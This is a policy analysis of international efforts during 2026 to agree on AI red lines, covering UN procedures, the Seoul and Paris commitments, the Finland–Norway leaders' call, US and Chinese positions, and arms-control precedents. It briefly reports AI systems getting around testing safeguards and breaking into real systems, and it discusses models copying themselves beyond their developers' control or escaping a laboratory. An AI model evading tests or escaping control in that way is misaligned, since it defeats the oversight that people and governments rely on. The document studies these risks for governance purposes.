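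The UN human rights office may also have influenced campaigners. Türk asked for limits on recursive self-improvement ten days before CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect published their statement, which made a similar demand. His predecessor, Michelle Bachelet, had called for bans on some AI applications in 2021, so the office did not need campaigners to suggest the idea.

Türk's support is still valuable because a diplomat can dismiss an open letter more easily than a request from the UN's most senior human rights official. However, he cannot bind governments or companies. Resolutions passed by the Human Rights Council, which has 47 member states, are not binding either. Its members brought their own competing proposals on AI to the September session, according to Arete News.

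### Routes that need no new agreement

Campaigners can also use existing UN procedures. The five coalitions recommend the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine each country's human rights record every few years. A rights group could supply evidence about a government's scoring system, and another state could then recommend ending it. The government under review may decline to act on the recommendation but must respond to it, which is more than UNESCO's network can require.

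Participants in the London session suggested going through the committees of experts that interpret human rights treaties. If the committee for the main treaty on civil and political rights concluded that scanning crowds always violates privacy, campaigners could cite that conclusion in national courts. Governments sometimes reject a committee's interpretation, and judges need not follow it, but the conclusion would address the question of proportionality that the High Court in London left open.

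They also mentioned UNCITRAL, the UN commission on trade law. It writes model laws that parliaments can adapt, so a group of willing countries could pass similar bans without waiting for everyone else, though the bans wouldn't bind states that disagreed. Some participants saw an advantage in involving fewer countries because they feared that governments, particularly undemocratic ones, would weaken any red line in larger UN negotiations until it meant little.

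Human rights reviews and committees are much better suited to red lines on surveillance or social scoring than to one on self-replicating AI. A model law could cover self-replication, but it would apply only in the countries that adopted it.

### The General Assembly's 2026 session

The Global Call suggested a UN resolution as one way for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. A General Assembly resolution, like the one adopted in 2024, would not bind states. But it could give campaigners a single list to cite, and the vote would show which governments opposed it.

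The documented steps in the Assembly's autumn session were procedural. On 16 October its president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair the next Global Dialogue. Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI governance (MAP-AI)* lists an open letter of 2 October in which a coalition of 80 organisations and experts asked governments to put human rights at the centre of AI governance.

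The new co-chairs will receive the next round of requests for red lines. Their meeting is due to take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, four months after the Global Call's deadline, and the scientific panel's next annual report will inform it.

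## Summits, groups of states and treaties

The Global Call asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, ideally by building on a promise that AI companies had made at a summit.

### The Seoul promise

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (quoted in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*). They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

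Companies have done better at publishing thresholds than at accepting limits. Their safety frameworks still differ, and each company can rewrite its own or decide that it has not crossed a threshold. The phrase "adequately mitigated" left room for this because the companies never agreed on who would judge adequacy.

The US government still relies on promises of this kind. In September 2026, AI executives signed an accord after a White House meeting. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) described the accord as "morally binding". In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Auditors could make such promises more credible, depending on what they are allowed to inspect and publish.

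### The campaign's plan for 2026

The Global Call's organisers wanted governments to turn the companies' promises into shared rules, and suggested several steps:

- Governments at the Delhi AI summit in February would endorse a first set of red lines, with shared risk thresholds that they could write into national law and purchasing rules.
- A group of willing countries would put red lines on the agendas of the G7, the G20 and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.
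- The UN's scientific panel would publish a brief on which red lines were clear and verifiable.
- The UN Global Dialogue in July would summarise the red lines in an outcome document.
- By the end of the year, either the UN General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or ministers from willing states would launch talks on a binding treaty.

The Delhi summit does not seem to have produced the endorsement. The campaign updated its website after the summit and mentioned its workshop there, but did not mention governments adopting any red lines, which it would very likely have reported.

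Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) reports that at a panel in Delhi on 20 February, Yoshua Bengio called for international agreements and for ways to verify that countries were keeping them. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared her country's position on AI to its position on aviation, where it builds no airliners but must care how other countries build them because it runs a busy airport. She also warned that poorly targeted rules could give citizens a false promise of protection.

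At the G7 summit in Evian in June, a dispute about access to American models overshadowed discussion of AI safety. On 12 June, days before the leaders met, Anthropic took its newest models offline to comply with a US order barring foreign nationals from using them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026), President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist".

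The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American models. In a joint statement, they asked officials to assess how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, as Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reported. News reports from the summit do not mention red lines. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum to set testing standards and told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

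The American order counts against the argument that governments will never restrict their own leading companies. The US government did so on security grounds, but it acted alone and restricted access to the models rather than their capabilities.

The two UN steps produced little for the campaign. The co-chairs of the Global Dialogue did not list red lines among their areas of emerging agreement. The scientific panel is not supposed to prescribe policy. According to El Balad, António Guterres welcomed the panel's first thematic brief in late September.

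### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement. The text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), warns of AI systems that have got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. The leaders made three requests:

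1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to scientific expertise.
3. UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

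The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the leaders had urged "binding safety measures", but the word "binding" does not appear in their statement. They asked companies for "mandatory" testing, but a test is mandatory only if someone other than the company can require it. They did not propose to forbid any use or behaviour of AI, and the capability thresholds, which Hindustan Times notes they left unspecified, would only trigger a meeting.

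Twenty-two people signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The other signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. South Korea did not sign either, as Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* pointed out.

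Stubb hoped that the United States and China would join later. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), he favoured a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, but he left the form open because some governments distrust the UN. The organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown or pause. These choices made the statement easier to sign, but the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, did not sign it.

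In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin rights group AlgorithmWatch, criticised the leaders for seeking a worldwide agreement, which he said would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing European law and laws against computer intrusion, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. Enforcement would be faster for harms that the law already covers, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems, but it would do less about self-replication, which few binding laws mention.

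### The Paris Declaration

Britain, France and Japan signed a different text seven weeks later. On 9 November, Macron brought together about 50 participants, some by video, including heads of government, company executives and researchers. The US Treasury Secretary took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but the United States did not sign the resulting declaration.

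| Government | September call | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No |
| China | No | No |
| India | No | No |
| Britain, France, Japan | No | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | No |
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway | Yes | Yes |

Counting Sierra Leone, which signed only in Paris, 24 countries had signed at least one of the two texts by 10 November.

Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies as signatories, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list does not include Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results and to work on sharing reports of serious incidents.

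Developers made one commitment that resembles a red line, agreeing to build in ways of shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. The Global Call's example goes further, since it would forbid anyone to develop a system that people could not immediately terminate. Under the Paris wording, a company could keep its promise even if its model had copied itself to someone else's computers or been released for anyone to download and run, because those copies would not be within its control.

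The declaration's wording changed during the launch. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, calls for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch government's version from the next day adds "verification". The Canadian version also lists four civil society signatories, including AI Safety Connect. In September, that group had asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement, but the declaration does not include this request.

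Of the 2026 texts, this one comes closest to the statement by willing states that the Global Call wanted. But the campaign wanted that statement to launch treaty talks, and the Paris signatories promised only "a structured framework for cooperation". The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which is compatible with shared testing but not with a universal prohibition.

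### What the United States and China say

The US government objects in principle to international control of AI. In September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. At the Paris summit that February, Vice President JD Vance had criticised Europe's "excessive regulation" (Jackson, 2025, *4 Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*). The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China and 60 other countries signed.

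Two days before the leaders' call in 2026, President Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. He has argued that the United States needs to keep its lead over China, according to the Slovak site Refresher. The Global Call's website nevertheless lists Vance among the leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails. It doesn't quote him, and the claim is hard to reconcile with what he said in Paris.

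China speaks much more warmly about cooperation. At the same Paris summit, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing said China was willing to work with others to "promote development, safeguard security, and share achievements" in AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. But neither named anything China would stop doing, and "safeguard security" could describe a treaty against dangerous models or a government's surveillance of its citizens. China did not sign the September call or the Paris Declaration, and Mesazhi reports that Beijing, like Washington, has rejected calls to slow AI down.

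Better drafting could help clarify which red lines China would accept, because its general statements leave its position on most specific prohibitions unclear. It would do little to change the American position, because the US government objects to both the content of a red line and the international body that would enforce it.

In 2024, the two countries did agree on one limit, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement without inspections, but it covered the first example on the Global Call's list. In September 2026, American and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to The Jakarta Post. A bilateral agreement would avoid Washington's objection to international bodies, but it would give everyone else no say in the terms.

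### Reading AI into existing weapons treaties

The Future Society reports that several participants in the London session at the Athens Roundtable preferred using existing treaties to negotiating new ones. They thought the treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons already contained red lines, so campaigners would only have to show that those red lines apply to what AI systems do.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best example. The argument has four steps:

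1. The convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose, not by a closed list of substances. A poison that an AI system designs tomorrow is therefore already illegal if somebody intends to use it as a weapon.
2. Member states must not assist anyone "in any way" to make such weapons.
3. They must also pass criminal laws that apply these prohibitions to people and companies on their territory.
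4. A state therefore fails in its duties if it knowingly lets a company release a model that can teach a novice to make a nerve agent.

Governments could accept the first three steps and reject the last. A state might argue that a general-purpose model is more like a chemistry library than an accomplice, and that the company never meant to help a poisoner. The reply to this argument would be much stronger if the company's own tests had shown substantial uplift before release, because nobody could then claim ignorance. Test results could therefore gain legal weight that they do not have today.

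The other two treaties fit less well. The Biological Weapons Convention has similar prohibitions but no inspectorate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is mainly about stopping more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, so its ban on assistance does not clearly cover a model that helps a terrorist group.

The London participants hoped that courts would settle the matter, but a treaty's members can also agree on an interpretation themselves. In 2021, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention decided by vote that police may not spray drugs that act on the central nervous system, a point the treaty had left in dispute. They could in principle adopt a similar decision on AI.

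In March 2026, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, began some of the groundwork for red lines with a list of possible AI misuses. Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, has signed the Global Call, and the campaign hopes such lists will become the basis of red lines. A list from the OPCW would have more authority with governments than one from campaigners. But the list covers what people might do with AI, and the convention already forbids the worst of these misuses. To create a red line for AI developers, member states would have to decide how much a model may help with such misuses and who would test models for this.

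This route also covers only weapons. No treaty of this kind deals with systems that copy themselves, and campaigners against social scoring or mass surveillance have to rely on human rights law.

### Chemical weapons, landmines and ozone

The Global Call's organisers cite earlier treaties as proof that rival states can agree on prohibitions. How encouraging these treaties are for AI depends on whether outsiders can detect a breach, whether those states want the same outcome, and whether a treaty can work without the largest powers.

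| Treaty | Can outsiders see a breach? | Do rivals want the same outcome? | Does it work without the largest powers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Often, because inspectors visit declared sites, but states can hide stocks | Largely | Unknown, because the largest powers joined |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Usually, because mines injure people and stay in the ground | Not entirely, because several large armies want to keep mines | Partly |
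| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Yes, because scientists can measure the gases in the air | Yes | Unknown, because every state joined |

Chemical weapons are the campaign's strongest example of verification. Inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. That total excludes any weapons that states did not declare. Syria joined the convention in 2013, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had gone on using chemical weapons. AI would be even harder to inspect, because a company can copy a dangerous model onto a few hard drives in an afternoon, while a chemical stockpile needs tanks and guards and takes years to destroy.

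**Ozone** is the easiest case. In 2018, scientists found from air samples that emissions of one banned gas had risen unexpectedly, and the following year they traced much of the increase to eastern China. No instrument can detect a dangerous AI model from a distance like this. Outsiders may notice a large data centre but cannot tell what its owner is training there. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for the gases they gave up, whereas a developer that gives up self-improving AI has no equally profitable replacement.

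The Montreal Protocol offers one useful model, because it restricted trade in the banned substances with countries that did not join. The Beijing scientists' proposal to make market access depend on safety audits would put similar pressure on governments, at least where other countries could do without their products.

The **landmine ban** is middle powers' favorite example. Canada invited other governments to negotiate it in October 1996, and they signed it 14 months later without the United States, Russia or China. The Global Call gave governments about 15 months, so its deadline had a precedent. But campaigners had spent several years building support for the mine ban before Canada's invitation, and everyone knew what a mine was. In 2026 no government had offered to lead talks on an AI treaty, and nobody had drafted one.

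As a treaty without the great powers, the mine ban is a good precedent for many use red lines but a poor one for most behaviour red lines. A country that gives up mines makes its own fields safer whatever its neighbours do, and a country that bans social scoring protects its own citizens even if China and the United States stay outside the treaty. But banning self-replicating AI gives a country little protection from a system that escapes from a laboratory in California or Beijing.

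The treaty banning anti-personnel mines is also less secure than campaigners once hoped. Finland and the three Baltic states left it in the winter of 2025–26, and Poland followed, because they wanted mines to deter Russia. States may abandon a prohibition when they feel threatened, even after keeping it for decades.

### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for longer than any other AI red line. These weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Not all autonomous weapons use AI, and a remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense.

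In 2009, academics founded a committee to campaign for limits on armed robots. The coalition Stop Killer Robots started in 2013, and in 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots now calls for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that humans cannot meaningfully control, and for restrictions on the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants similar rules.

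Diplomats took up the issue under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. The treaty was a reasonable choice because its members had banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army used them widely. But members normally decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 states can block a decision.

That rule determined the result of the review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding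 Agreement*. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with drones, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, the news site LB.ua reported.

The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November. InfoCom reported that, according to diplomats, some formal sessions had been cancelled because of Russian objections to the rules of procedure. The conference gave experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity.

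Nakamitsu has some reason for optimism. After more than a decade of discussion, governments have agreed to write a text, and the United States and Russia did not use their power to stop them. Both countries will still have that power in 2028, when they could insist on a non-binding text.

Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate without the consensus rule, as the countries that banned landmines did after disappointing talks under the same convention. In October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee called for negotiations on an instrument. But a treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would not bind some of the armies most likely to use these weapons. It might still make the weapons less acceptable, as the mine ban did for mines.

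Verification would be a problem even if every state joined, as the London participants warned. Public information often does not show how much a person was involved in an attack. A ban on weapons that target people would be somewhat easier to check, because experts could examine how a captured weapon chooses its targets.

This record is discouraging for the Global Call. The effort to restrict autonomous weapons had a recognisable subject, a dedicated campaign, a UN forum and the support of most governments, yet 13 years of talks have not produced a binding rule. Agreement on other AI red lines might come faster if the great powers fear the outcome more than they want the capability, as they may with loss of control, but it is likely to take at least as long where armies want the capability, as they do with cyberattacks.

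### The end-of-2026 deadline

Governments have not met the Global Call's goal of having AI red lines already in operation, with robust enforcement. By 5 December 2026 they had no international agreement on red lines, and none of the year's summits had launched negotiations on one. A General Assembly resolution in the last weeks of December would still fall short of the goal, because it would only invite states to start negotiating.

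The vote by 163 states on autonomous weapons comes closest to a success, and it concerns one of the campaign's ten examples of red lines. The experts on autonomous weapons have until 2028 to finish their work. Britain has said it will give AI a prominent place in its G20 presidency in 2027.
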